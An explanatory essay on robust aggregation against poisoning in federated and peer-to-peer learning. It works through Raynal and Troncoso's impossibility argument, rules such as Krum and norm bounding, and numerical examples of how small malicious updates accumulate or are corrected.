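# Why robust aggregation in federated learning cannot remove the risk of poisoning without blocking learning

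## What are collaborative learning, poisoning and robust aggregation?

In collaborative learning, several parties train a machine-learning model together without sharing their data. Hospitals, for instance, may want a diagnostic model that learns from all their patients, even though they are not allowed to share patient records. Each participant trains the model on its own data and shares only an *update*, a list of numbers that describes how the training changed the model. Farhadkhani (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, distinguishes federated learning, in which participants exchange updates through a server, from decentralised or peer-to-peer learning, in which they exchange updates directly.

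Nobody can check an update against the private data behind it, so a participant can send a false one and corrupt the model for everyone. The usual defence is a *robust aggregator*, a rule that combines the updates while rejecting or limiting those it classifies as harmful. In *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025), Raynal and Troncoso cite some twenty papers that propose such rules. They sort most of the rules into two families and argue that neither can remove the risk of manipulation while participants still learn from one another.

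### One round of training

In federated learning, the server holds a common model, which consists of adjustable numbers called weights. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which the server starts each round by sending the current weights to some of the participants. Each of them trains the model on its own data by gradient descent, which means repeatedly measuring how far the model's outputs are from the right answers (the *loss*) and making the small change to the weights that lowers the loss fastest. It then subtracts the weights it received from its new weights and sends the difference to the server. The server combines the differences, normally by a weighted average, adds the result to the common model and starts the next round. In other systems, participants send their new weights whole, or the gradient from a single step, and all of these count as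 updates.

Robustness depends on the step that combines the updates. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, write the new model as the old model plus A(updates), where A is any aggregator. If A is the plain average, the procedure is federated averaging, the most common algorithm in the field. A robust version replaces the average with another aggregator and leaves the rest of the round unchanged.

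In a peer-to-peer network, each participant holds its own model and communicates only with its neighbours. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) describes a round in which each participant takes a training step on its own data, exchanges models with its neighbours, and forms a weighted average of their models and its own. The weights, called *mixing weights*, are non-negative and sum to one. If everyone is honest and the network is connected, repeated mixing pulls the models towards a common average. Each participant must judge updates on its own, seeing only those from its neighbours, and a malicious neighbour can send different models to different participants. He et al. therefore measure an attacker's power by the mixing weight that honest participants give it, rather than by the attackers' share of the network's members, since one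 well-connected attacker can do more harm than many with few connections.

In both forms, the raw data stay where they are, so an X-ray never leaves the hospital. But the update does leave, and it depends on the data. Lycklama and colleagues cite work in which people who could see individual gradients reconstructed sensitive training data from them. Many federated systems therefore use *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol in which participants encrypt their updates so that the server can recover only the combined result. This protects honest participants but also hides attackers, because a server that sees only a sum cannot compare one update with another. Most robust aggregators need to make that comparison, and according to the same paper, running them under encryption takes too many resources to be practical.

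### Malicious participants and heterogeneous data

A *malicious* participant may send any update and may coordinate with others. The technical literature calls such participants *Byzantine*, after a 1982 paper in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease described unreliable computers as generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. The definition is deliberately broad, because a rule that withstands arbitrary updates also withstands broken hardware and software bugs. Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary. He et al. assume the attacker knows the data, models and algorithm of every honest participant but cannot alter their models or messages. Raynal and Troncoso assume it knows at least the public training settings and the updates it receives. For federated learning, they also assume the server is honest, since a malicious server could send out any model. The number of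 participants is n and the number of malicious ones is f. Theorems in this field usually require f to be less than half of n.

*Poisoning* means corrupting a model through the data or updates used to train it. In *data poisoning*, an attacker changes only its training examples, for instance by mislabeling some, and otherwise follows the protocol. In *model poisoning*, the attacker chooses the update directly, which gives it far more freedom.

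Attacks also differ in aim. *Untargeted* poisoning lowers the model's overall performance. Lycklama and colleagues consider this less insidious, because the server eventually detects that accuracy has stopped rising. *Targeted* poisoning changes the output on inputs the attacker chooses and leaves overall accuracy high, so the usual tests don't detect it. In Lycklama and colleagues' experiments, the attacker tried to make a digit classifier read a 7 as a 1 and an image classifier label green cars as birds. With plain averaging, a single malicious participant among the 30 or 40 in a round could plant either error in that one round, because it could enlarge its update until it outweighed all the others.

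Honest updates differ too, because honest participants hold different data, a condition called *heterogeneity*. For example, one hospital may treat mostly children and another mostly old people. Data are *IID* (independent and identically distributed) when every participant draws examples from the same source, and non-IID otherwise. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) measures heterogeneity as the average squared distance between each honest participant's gradient and the average honest gradient, and assumes that this never exceeds some number G². If G is zero, all honest participants send the same gradient when they calculate it on their full data. As G grows, an honest participant with unusual data looks more like an attacker, and a server that sees only the updates may be unable to tell them apart.

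### Why a plain average fails

Suppose a model has a single parameter and five participants send updates. Four are honest and send 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the honest average is 3. The fifth is malicious. If it sends 488, the average of all five is 100. If it sends −512, the average is −100. To produce any average it wants, it multiplies that average by five and subtracts the sum of the honest updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved more generally, in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, that when the server adds up the updates with any fixed non-zero weights, one malicious participant can make the total equal any vector. Unequal weights do not help unless the server already knows whose weight to set to zero.

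The median, the middle value when the five are sorted, does better. It is 4 if the false update is 488 and 2 if the false update is −512. The *trimmed mean* discards the f̂ lowest and f̂ highest values and averages the rest, where f̂ is the number of malicious participants that the aggregator is set to tolerate. With f̂ = 1, it is (2 + 4 + 5)/3 ≈ 3.67 in the first case and (1 + 2 + 4)/3 ≈ 2.33 in the second. For a model with many weights, the aggregator applies both rules to each weight separately.

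No false update, however extreme, can push the median of these numbers outside the range from 2 to 4, or the trimmed mean outside the range from 2.33 to 3.67. The attacker can still shift the result within those ranges, and their width depends on how much the honest updates differ. If the four honest updates had been 2.9, 3, 3 and 3.1, the median would have been 3 whatever the fifth participant sent. The protection also depends on f̂. Two attackers who both send huge values defeat a trimmed mean with f̂ = 1, because one of the two values survives the trimming.

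### How robust aggregators judge an update

Many aggregators give each update a score and act on those whose score passes an *acceptance threshold*, δ. Raynal and Troncoso start from an ideal score, which is the largest error the model would make on any possible input after incorporating the update. No participant can calculate this score, because nobody holds all possible inputs. Existing rules use substitutes, most of which compare the update with a reference assumed to be sound.

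*Distance-based* aggregators compare the numbers in an update θ with those in a reference θ\*. The score is the distance between them, Δ(θ, θ\*). Raynal and Troncoso allow Δ to be any mathematical distance, meaning that it is never negative, is zero between a point and itself, is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality. The rules below use straight-line distance or its square.

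Multi-Krum runs at the server and selects updates that lie close to others. In Blanchard and colleagues' version, an update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates. The basic rule, Krum, outputs the single update with the lowest score, while Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, commonly n − f of them. In the example, with 488 as the false update, each score covers the two nearest neighbours. The honest updates score 10, 5, 5 and 10, and the false one scores 467,545. Multi-Krum keeps the four with the lowest scores and returns 3, the honest average. The score must cover only near neighbours because, if it covered all other updates, several attackers could send remote values to shift the centre of the whole group, and another could send a value at that shifted centre and have it selected.

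Raynal and Troncoso treat the Krum score as the distance to a single reference, which the server recalculates every round from everybody's updates. This is only approximately right, because each update has its own set of neighbours. Even for the five numbers above, no single point lies at the distances that the scores would require. The reference is better thought of as the group of updates nearest to the one being scored.

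Norm bounding uses a much simpler reference, the zero update, which would leave the model unchanged. The server announces a maximum length, or *norm*, and accepts only updates within it. Honest participants shorten theirs beforehand if necessary. With a bound of 5 in the example, all four honest updates pass and the attacker can send at most 5 or −5, so the average must fall between 1.4 and 3.4. RoFL, the system of Lycklama and colleagues, enforces the bound on encrypted updates by having each participant attach a cryptographic proof that its update respects the bound, which the server can check without seeing the update. In their experiments, a bound of 4 or 5, depending on the task, stopped the one-round attacks on digits and cars. They found norm bounds of limited use against attacks on rare kinds of input.

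In *self-centred clipping*, the peer-to-peer rule that He and colleagues have since renamed ClippedGossip, each participant uses every neighbour's model but limits how far each one can differ from its own. If a neighbour's model lies within δ of its own, the participant leaves it unchanged. If it lies further away, the participant shortens the difference to δ, keeping its direction. It then averages the results. Suppose the participant whose value is 2 gives all five values equal weight and sets δ to 2. The differences from its own value are −1, 0, 2, 3 and 486, which clipping turns into −1, 0, 2, 2 and 2. Their average is 1, so the participant moves from 2 to 3. If the attacker had sent −512 instead, the participant would have moved only to 2.2. An attacker can move the participant by at most δ times the attacker's mixing weight, and the same limit applies to an honest neighbour who has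 much to teach.

*Behaviour-based* aggregators test how the model performs with an update, rather than examining the update's numbers. Their score is π(θ) − π(θ\*), where π is a measure of performance, such as the error rate on test data, and θ\* is again a reference. A positive score means the update performs worse than the reference.

RD-SVM, a peer-to-peer rule by Yang and Bajwa, applies this idea to support vector machines, a type of classifier that separates two classes by a boundary with as wide a margin as possible. Each participant calculates the *hinge loss* of a neighbour's model, a penalty for wrong answers and for right answers too close to the boundary. The participant rejects the neighbour's model if its loss is higher than that of the participant's own current model. *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) says that RD-SVM goes through all the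 data samples at every iteration and is better suited to linear classifiers than to other models.

*Error-rate rejection* scores an update by how much it increases the model's error rate. The evaluator builds one model from all the available updates and another that leaves out the update being scored, then measures the error rate of both on a test set. If the error is 8 per cent with the update and 6 per cent without it, the update scores two percentage points. After scoring every update, the evaluator rejects the f with the highest scores. The model without the update serves as the reference, and it is built from other participants' updates, some of which may be malicious.

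| Rule | Family | Reference | Treatment of a suspect update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | distance-based | the nearest other updates | left out of the average |
| Norm bounding (RoFL) | distance-based | the zero update | refused by the server |
| Self-centred clipping | distance-based | the participant's own model | shortened to length δ |
| RD-SVM | behaviour-based | the participant's own current model | rejected |
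| Error-rate rejection | behaviour-based | the model built without the update | rejected if among the f worst |

The median and the trimmed mean do not fit this scheme well. Raynal and Troncoso list the work that introduced them among the distance-based rules, but neither rule scores whole updates. A trimmed mean, for example, may discard a participant's value for one weight and keep its value for another.

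### What (f, κ)-robustness guarantees

Theorists have needed a way to state how good an aggregator is without listing attacks one by one. The definition now in general use comes from Allouah and colleagues. An aggregator F is *(f, κ)-robust* if, for any n updates and any group S of n − f among them,

$$\left\|F(x_1,\ldots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\right\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\left\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\right\|^2 ,$$

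where x̄ with the subscript S is the average of the group and |S| is its size. In words: the squared distance between the aggregator's output and the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. A small κ means a close estimate, though no aggregator that tolerates even one attacker can bring κ down to zero.

In the example, the honest updates 1, 2, 4 and 5 have a variance of 2.5. When the attacker sends 488, the median is 1 away from the honest average, so its squared error is 0.4 times the variance. This ratio is about 0.18 for the trimmed mean and about 3,764 for the plain average. The plain average's ratio grows without limit as the attacker sends larger numbers, so no κ can bound it.

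The condition covers every group of n − f updates because the server cannot identify the honest group. The participant who sent 488 may have been honest, with very unusual data, and the one who sent 1 may have been the attacker. In that case, the honest average is 124.75, and the trimmed mean, still 3.67, differs from it by 121. The squared error is still only about a third of the variance, because the honest updates are now so far apart. The guarantee therefore holds, even though the aggregator has discarded nearly everything the unusual participant contributed.

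Allouah and colleagues proved (f, κ)-robustness for the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof for Multi-Krum, which practitioners had long preferred to Krum. A fixed norm bound does not satisfy the definition. If all four honest participants send 3, their variance is zero and the output must be exactly 3, but an attacker who sends 5 under a bound of 5 moves the average to 3.4. Self-centred clipping meets a related condition in a fully connected network, provided that δ suits the spread of the honest models. He and colleagues set δ to zero when those models are identical. Behaviour-based rules do not fit the definition as it stands, because their output depends on test data as well as on the updates.

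The inequality does not require the aggregator to identify the attackers. Sending 488 had no effect on the result. If the malicious participant sends 6 instead, its update has close neighbours, and the honest update 1 has the highest Krum score of the five. Multi-Krum discards the 1, keeps the 6 and returns 4.25, whereas the honest average is 3. The squared error is 0.625 times the honest variance, which the guarantee for Multi-Krum permits.

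## What exactly is said to be impossible?

In the last example, Multi-Krum kept a false update, discarded an honest one and still met its guarantee. Raynal and Troncoso set a stricter standard, under which a participant must be able to recognise each harmful update. They argue that no distance-based or behaviour-based aggregator can meet this standard for a participant that still has something to learn from the others.

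Raynal and Troncoso strengthened their claim between versions of the paper. In the first version of the preprint, from 2024, they argued that distance-based rules cannot reliably identify malicious updates and that behaviour-based rules conflict with learning. They left open whether their theorem about behaviour-based rules also covers distance-based ones. In the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, from May 2025, they claimed a proof for both families, concluded that anyone who wants to learn from collaboration "must always accept the risk" of harmful manipulation, and called existing robust aggregators unsuitable for medicine and self-driving cars.

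### Why nobody can calculate the ideal score

The ideal score of an update θ, the largest error it could cause on any input, is

$$R^{*}(\theta)=\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(m_\theta,(x,y)\big),$$

where 𝒟 is the *domain*, meaning every input x the model could meet together with its right answer y, m with the subscript θ is the model after the update, and 𝓛 is the loss. The score uses the largest error because an average can hide a targeted attack. If a poisoned model misdiagnoses every patient with a rare disease and nobody else, its average error barely moves.

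A participant holds only a local dataset S, a small part of the domain 𝒟. The largest error on S cannot exceed the largest error on 𝒟, so a test on local data can reveal harm but cannot rule it out. Suppose a poisoned diagnostic model fails on one patient in 2,000. A hospital that tests it on 500 randomly chosen records has a 78 per cent chance of seeing no failure. With 5,000 records, the chance is still 8 per cent. Both figures assume that the records come from the same population as future patients. If the attacker picks a kind of patient that the hospital has never treated, testing on more of its own records won't help.

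Pooling all the participants' data would not be enough either, because the model will meet new patients after training.

### The detection game

Raynal and Troncoso define "recognising a harmful update" precisely by using a *security game*, a device from cryptography. A security game is an imaginary contest with fixed rules between a referee, called the challenger, and a player. In cryptography the player is normally an attacker, and a scheme counts as secure if no attacker can win. In their game the player is the participant who evaluates updates, so a win is good for the defence. The paper still calls this player the "adversary", which is easy to misread.

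The detection game, R-IND (the second part stands for indistinguishability), goes as follows:

1. The player has its local dataset S and an aggregator with an acceptance threshold δ.
2. The referee secretly picks one of two sources of updates at random. One source produces benign updates and the other malicious ones.
3. The referee gives the player an update from that source. The rules can also let the player see other participants' updates first, as a server would.
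4. The player scores the update with the aggregator's rule and answers "benign" or "malicious". It wins if the answer is right.

A player who guesses wins half the time. Raynal and Troncoso call this an "advantage" of 0.5, so they use the word to mean the chance of winning. Cryptographers often subtract the chance of winning by guessing, which would make the advantage here zero.

The rules do not fix what the malicious source sends, so that the game can represent any attack. In the earlier example, honest participants send 1, 2, 4 and 5 and the server applies a norm bound of 5. If the malicious source sends 488, the server wins every time. If it sends −5, every update is within the bound, so the server always answers "benign" and is right half the time. An aggregator that guarantees detection must win against every malicious source, so a single source that defeats it refutes the guarantee.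 This refutation does not measure how much damage the accepted updates do.

The word "malicious" also means different things in the two theorems. In the theorem about distance, it describes updates that an attacker constructs to manipulate the model. In the theorem about behaviour, an update is malicious if its true score, measured on the whole domain, exceeds δ, whoever sent it. A harmful update from an honest hospital with poor data therefore counts as malicious, and a harmless one from an attacker counts as benign. This definition makes sense if the concern is patient safety, since a bad update hurts patients whatever the sender intended. But it also means that errors in this version of the game are not necessarily successes for an attacker.

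### The learning game and learning potential

The second game measures how well a participant could do alone. Its name, L-EUF, is short for "learning existential unforgeability", after games in which a forger tries to produce a valid digital signature without the secret key. Here the player tries to produce a good model without the other participants' data. It trains a model m on S alone. The referee then compares the model's expected loss over the whole domain with the lowest expected loss that any model could reach. The player wins if

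$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(m,(x,y))\big]\;<\;\min_{m^*}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(m^*,(x,y))\big]+\varepsilon .$$

The smaller the margin ε, the closer the player must come to the best possible model. The referee has to be imaginary because no one can calculate either side of the inequality.

Raynal and Troncoso compare two rounds of this game, one in which a participant trains on its own data and one in which it trains on the combined data of all participants. The participant's *learning potential* is its chance of winning with everyone's data minus its chance of winning with its own. Training on the combined data is the best case for collaboration, because exchanging and combining updates may lose information that the raw data contain.

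Suppose that half of all patients are children and half are old people. The best possible model misdiagnoses 5 per cent of them, and ε is two percentage points, so a model wins if its error rate is below 7 per cent. A small hospital has 200 records, all of children. A large one has 50,000 records of patients of all ages. Whether either hospital's model wins is partly luck, because it depends on which patients happened to come in and on random choices during training. The figures below are invented for illustration.

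| | Small hospital | Large hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate with its own data | 20% | 6% |
| Chance of winning with its own data | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Chance of winning with everyone's data | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Learning potential | 0.93 | 0.05 |

Suppose that the common model misdiagnoses 6 per cent of children and 30 per cent of old people, or 18 per cent of all patients. It then receives two updates, an honest one that would cut the error rate for old people to 10 per cent and a poisoned one that would raise it to 60 per cent. Neither changes any diagnosis for children. The large hospital can test both and see that the honest update lowers the overall error rate to 8 per cent and the poisoned one raises it to 33 per cent. The small hospital measures 6 per cent in both cases, because it has only children to test on. If it judges by its own tests, it must accept both updates or reject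 both. Accepting both lets in the poisoned update, and rejecting both means giving up the knowledge about old people that it joined to get.

The server can also play the learning game, because it learns a model on the participants' behalf. Its learning potential measures how much it needs their updates. Raynal and Troncoso argue that if the server already holds data good enough to judge every update, it could train the model itself and send the result to everyone.

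The experiments use a simpler measure of learning potential, the accuracy of a model trained on everyone's data minus that of a model trained only on the participant's own. The two measures can give different results. If the combined data cut the small hospital's error rate from 20 to 8 per cent but never below 7, its learning potential under the rules of the game would be zero, despite the large improvement. The difference in accuracy is closer to what a hospital would mean by having something to learn.

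### What the two theorems state

The distance theorem applies to any distance Δ, any reference θ\* and any acceptance threshold δ. Unless every update within the threshold is benign, a strategic attacker can always construct a malicious update that the aggregator accepts. Among updates within the threshold, the participant can do no better than guess in the detection game.

The theorem's "unless" clause leaves room for a distance and a reference that together make every nearby update benign. Raynal and Troncoso argue that current choices, such as a bound on the norm, don't achieve this, and they leave the search for better ones to future work. The theorem also doesn't involve the learning game. The connection with learning comes from a separate argument that a smaller threshold δ slows attackers but also limits what honest participants can contribute.

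The behaviour theorem connects the two games. In the version where "malicious" means a true score above δ, Raynal and Troncoso state that a participant's advantage in the learning game is proportional to its advantage in the detection game, because success in both depends on how well the local data represent the domain. They conclude that a participant able to evaluate updates accurately has little to learn from others, and that one with much to learn will misjudge some updates.

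If advantage is the chance of winning, "proportional" cannot be meant literally, because the ratio between the two chances would have to be the same for every participant. A participant with almost no data may never win the learning game but can win the detection game half the time by guessing, so its ratio of learning to detection is zero. A participant with nearly perfect data wins both games almost every time, so its ratio is close to one. It is more defensible to say that the two chances tend to rise and fall together.

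The learning game also differs from the ideal score because it uses average loss rather than the largest error. With a margin of two percentage points, a model can win the game even if it misdiagnoses every patient with a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A participant who wins may therefore have too little data on that disease to notice an attack on it. For targeted poisoning, the defender is worse off than the theorem alone would suggest, because having little to learn on average does not ensure good detection.

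### Three readings of the claim

The theorems support the claim that "robust aggregators cannot remove the risk" only in the sense that detection is never perfect. They do not support the claim that the damage has no limit or that collaborating brings no benefit.

Imperfect detection means that an aggregator will accept some harmful updates or reject some useful ones. The distance theorem establishes this for any threshold that lets a harmful update through. In the behaviour theorem, the mistakes depend on what the participant still has to learn. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey of learning across networks of connected devices, describes the same difficulty without the games. It reports that heterogeneous data can cause robust aggregators to reject useful updates from unusual participants or accept malicious updates that resemble them.

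Neither theorem quantifies the harm, and failing to detect a false update does not make the damage unlimited. Under the norm bound of 5, the server cannot recognise −5 as false, yet that update can pull the average down only from 3 to 1.4. The (f, κ)-robustness of Allouah and colleagues also limits the damage without detecting false updates. Such limits apply to a single round, though an attacker can take part in many, and they restrict the change in the model's weights rather than the largest error on any patient.

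The theorems also leave open whether a participant would do better to stay out. Suppose the small hospital's model has an error rate of 20 per cent when trained alone and 11 per cent when trained with others, some of them undetected attackers. The hospital has gained accuracy even though detection failed. Whether that gain is worth having depends on which errors remain. If the shared model misses every case of a treatable cancer, the hospital may prefer its own less accurate model. The behaviour theorem implies that the participants with the most to gain are also the worst at judging what they receive. This is a reason for caution, but it does not settle whether they should join.

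The theorems alone are therefore not enough to support the conclusion about high-stakes uses. Judging an aggregator unsuitable for a hospital also requires knowing how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do, and how good the hospital's alternative is. Raynal and Troncoso base part of their argument on experiments with medical and driving data. In the preprint, they also conceded that a trade-off between security and learning that is unacceptable in medicine might be acceptable in some other uses, such as predictions for advertising.

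### What lies outside the proofs

Raynal and Troncoso exclude defences that inspect the training data, because those data are private. They also exclude methods that participants apply locally, such as removing suspicious examples before training or using a loss function that such examples affect less, because an attacker can skip these steps. This exclusion makes sense for a malicious participant, but an honest hospital whose records an outsider has tampered with might still benefit from cleaning them, and the theorems don't cover that case. Finally, they exclude rules that protect only against failures without an attacker, such as unreliable connections or participants who drop out.

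They say that their two families cover every other technique they know of. But the detection game cannot directly measure the median or the trimmed mean, because neither accepts or rejects an update as a whole. An analysis of these two rules has to start from the combined result.

Hybrids, which test an update by both distance and behaviour, have not been analysed. Raynal and Troncoso expect them to face the same conflict, because neither test makes up for the other's weaknesses. This is plausible, but they do not prove it. A hybrid accepts only updates that pass both tests, which leaves an attacker fewer options than either test alone. Still, the small hospital would be little better at detecting the poisoned update, which passes the behaviour test because it does not change children's diagnoses. The attacker could shorten the update until it also passed the distance test. If the shortened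 version still left the children's diagnoses unchanged, the hospital would accept it, although each such update would probably do less harm.

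## Why can distance not tell malicious updates from honest ones?

Distance measures how far an update would move the model's weights, which is a poor guide to how the update would affect the model's behavior. A small change to a few weights can alter the diagnosis of a rare disease, while a much larger change may leave every diagnosis unchanged. Raynal and Troncoso compare limiting the length of updates to running gradient descent with control over the size of each step but not its direction.

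Defences that compare updates with a reference are still common. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, names straight-line distance and *cosine similarity* as two usual measures. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two updates and ignores their lengths. Both measures rest on the assumption that honest updates, though they vary, broadly agree with the reference. Although cosine similarity checks direction, Raynal and Troncoso's argument still applies to it, because a limit on cosine similarity amounts to a limit on the angle, and angles meet the argument's requirements for a distance.

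When honest updates differ more from each other, a false update can differ more from them without standing out. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark study of poisoning attacks and defences, reports that small changes from a few participants can disrupt training and still pass the defences if they stay within the normal spread of honest updates. One attack in the study keeps the false update's distance from every honest update below the largest distance between two honest ones. If the honest updates are again 1, 2, 4 and 5, a false update of 4.9 is at most 3.9 away from any of them, while 1 and 5 are 4 apart. A rule that rejects 4.9 for being too far from another update must therefore also reject the honest 1 and 5. The false update raises the average only from 3 to 3.38, so an attacker who hides this way does little damage in a single round.

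### From perfect detection to learning alone

The distance theorem still allows a defense to work if it can enclose only benign updates. In the revised version of their paper, Raynal and Troncoso argue that no participant who needs to learn from others can do this. Their Theorem V.1 connects detection to the learning game, which the earlier theorem did not. If a participant with a distance-based rule always wins the detection game, it also always wins the learning game with its own data alone, however small the margin ε, so its learning potential is zero.

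The proof is a sketch in four steps:

1. Suppose a participant has chosen the distance, the reference θ\* and the threshold δ so well that every update within δ of θ\* is benign and every update beyond δ is malicious.
2. To choose them, it needed the same knowledge that separates updates that help the model learn from updates that hinder it.
3. It can therefore search the region within δ of θ\* and test one candidate after another until it finds updates that help.
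4. With those updates it builds a model as good as any model can be, and it has received nothing from anyone.

The boundary in step 1 has to exclude malicious updates and admit honest ones. A server could easily set a norm bound so small that no accepted update changes the model noticeably. Every accepted update would then be harmless, but the server would also reject nearly every honest update as malicious and lose the game.

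### Gaps in the proof

Theorem V.1 applies only to a participant that never makes a mistake. It does not show how much a participant that wins the detection game 99 times in 100 could still learn from others. Raynal and Troncoso add that whenever detection is imperfect, some attacker can exploit the errors. This follows from the definition of the game.

Step 3 sets no limit on how long the search can take. Raynal and Troncoso acknowledge that the search is inefficient, but that understates the problem. A toy model with 100 weights, each limited to ten possible values, has 10¹⁰⁰ versions, and real models have millions of weights. Recognising a good answer is often far easier than finding one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. A hospital that could recognise good updates but not find them would still have good reason to collaborate, because its partners would find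 them. Cryptographers usually avoid this difficulty by requiring that such a proof use only feasible computations.

The proof depends on step 2, which assumes that "not harmful" and "helpful" are the same property. But an update of zero is harmless without improving the model. A participant might know enough to exclude harmful updates without knowing which of the remaining ones would improve its model most.

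The theorem also doesn't depend on the ordinary meaning of distance, because it allows any mathematical distance. A participant with a complete list of good updates could define any two different good updates as 1 apart and every other pair of different updates as 2 apart. This measure satisfies the triangle inequality and all the other requirements, and a threshold of 1.5 around any good update encloses exactly the good ones. It separates good updates from bad only because it was built from the list, and the same proof would work for any rule that accepts some updates and rejects others. The proof therefore cannot explain why straight-line distance in particular fails.

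Finally, a participant can get the knowledge it needs from the others. For example, a server with no data of its own might receive updates from five hospitals. Four are honest, and their data are so alike that they all send 3. If the server takes the median as its reference and rejects anything measurably different, it catches every false update, even though it has everything to learn. Its knowledge comes from the assumption that most participants are honest, which the proof sketch leaves out. The conflict remains for the hospitals, which have little to learn from one another because their data are so alike. The method also stops working once honest updates differ, because the server must then widen its threshold and let some false updates in.

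The case against current aggregation rules therefore depends less on Theorem V.1 than on how much an attacker can achieve with updates those rules accept.

### How small accepted steps add up

Training takes many rounds, and a malicious participant can shift the model in each one. Raynal and Troncoso point out that updates that each stay within δ can together move the model a distance of δ × τ over τ rounds. An attacker can divide the distance from the current model to a target model into steps shorter than δ. A smaller threshold delays this attack but doesn't prevent it. If training ends too early to reach the original target, the attacker can choose a nearer one.

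The product δ × τ describes the attacker's own updates. The shared model moves much less, because the aggregator averages those updates with everyone else's. With 20 participants, 2 of them malicious, and δ = 1, the attackers can shift the average by at most 2 × 1/20 = 0.1 a round, compared with sending the reference itself. Over 50 rounds, that adds up to at most 5, whereas δ × τ is 50. With δ = 5, they can shift it by up to 0.5 a round, or 25 over 50 rounds.

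These totals also require the attackers to push in the same direction every time. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) reports that malicious updates cancel out much of their own effect when they vary from round to round. If each push of 0.1 went in an unrelated direction, 50 of them would typically move the model by only about 0.7. But consistent pushes differ from honest updates, which do not keep the same pattern of signs round after round. The same paper describes a defence that checks for this difference and an altered attack designed to make it less clear.

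The threshold also limits honest participants. If all 18 send updates of length δ in the same direction, they move the average by 0.9δ, nine times as far as the attackers can. Raising or lowering δ changes both figures in proportion, so as long as the threshold limits everyone, adjusting it gives honest participants no relative advantage. Once δ exceeds the length of the honest updates, raising it further helps only the attackers.

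### How honest updates pull the model back

Adding up the attackers' steps leaves out what the honest participants do in the meantime. If an attack has moved the model to a place where it performs worse on their data, their next gradients point back towards better performance. Let d be the displacement, meaning how far the attackers have moved the model from where honest training would have taken it. If they push by p in every round and honest updates undo a fraction r of the displacement, then

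$$d_{t+1}=(1-r)\,d_t+p .$$

The displacement stops growing when the honest participants undo as much in each round as the attackers add, which happens at d = p/r. With a push p of 0.1 and a pull r of 10 per cent, the displacement reaches 0.65 after 10 rounds and 0.99 after 50, and levels off at 1.

| Honest pull per round | δ = 1: after 50 rounds | δ = 1: final displacement | δ = 5: after 50 rounds | δ = 5: final displacement |
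|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | 1 | 4.97 | 5 |
| 1% | 3.95 | 10 | 19.7 | 50 |
| none | 5 | no limit | 25 | no limit |

Honest updates do the least to reverse a malicious change when it affects only inputs missing from honest participants' data. If an attacker changes the model's answers only for a kind of patient that no honest hospital treats, the change doesn't raise any honest participant's loss, so their updates don't correct it. This fits the finding of Lycklama and colleagues that norm bounds helped little against attacks on rare inputs.

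Honest participants also pull less strongly when they disagree. Eighteen honest updates of length 1 add up to a length of 18 if they all point the same way, but to only about 4 if their directions are unrelated, and to less if they conflict. Two attackers, each limited to length 1, can fully cancel an honest total of length 2 or less. If the limit is fixed, the honest pull also weakens late in training, because participants commonly take smaller steps then, while attackers can push as hard as before.

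Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved a formal version of this argument. They considered rules without memory, such as the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, which ignore what each participant sent in earlier rounds. For every such rule, they showed, there is a training problem on which the final loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least an amount of the order of

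$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu} .$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in honest gradients, which arises because participants compute each gradient from a small random sample of their data. The number μ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and so how strongly honest gradients pull the model back towards that point.

A simple calculation gives the same formula. If the loss is quadratic with curvature μ, the honest gradient at distance d from the minimum is μd. A constant bias b in the average gradient holds the model at d = b/μ, where the loss is b²/2μ above its minimum. Karimireddy and colleagues also showed that no aggregator can guarantee a squared error smaller than roughly f/n times the variance of the honest gradients. An attacker can therefore hide a bias whose square is about that large in the noise, and substituting this value for b² gives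 the formula, apart from a constant factor.

Raynal and Troncoso are right that an attack can persist however long training lasts, but the objection that it need not grow forever is also correct. As long as μ is above zero, the formula gives a fixed minimum error that further training cannot lower. The error grows without limit only as μ approaches zero. The theorem also requires at least 4(1 + log t) malicious participants for t rounds, or about 20 for 50 rounds, so it doesn't directly cover an attack by two.

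Rules that use information from earlier rounds can do better. Karimireddy and colleagues have each honest participant send its *momentum*, a running average of its recent gradients, instead of its latest gradient. Averaging over about ten rounds reduces the variance of honest noise to roughly a tenth but doesn't shrink a push that always goes in the same direction, so the push becomes easier to detect. They proved that momentum combined with a suitable aggregator lets training converge despite attackers when honest data are IID. They also tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 5 of the 25 participants malicious. Against an attack that hides small pushes in honest noise, momentum with a clipping rule came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

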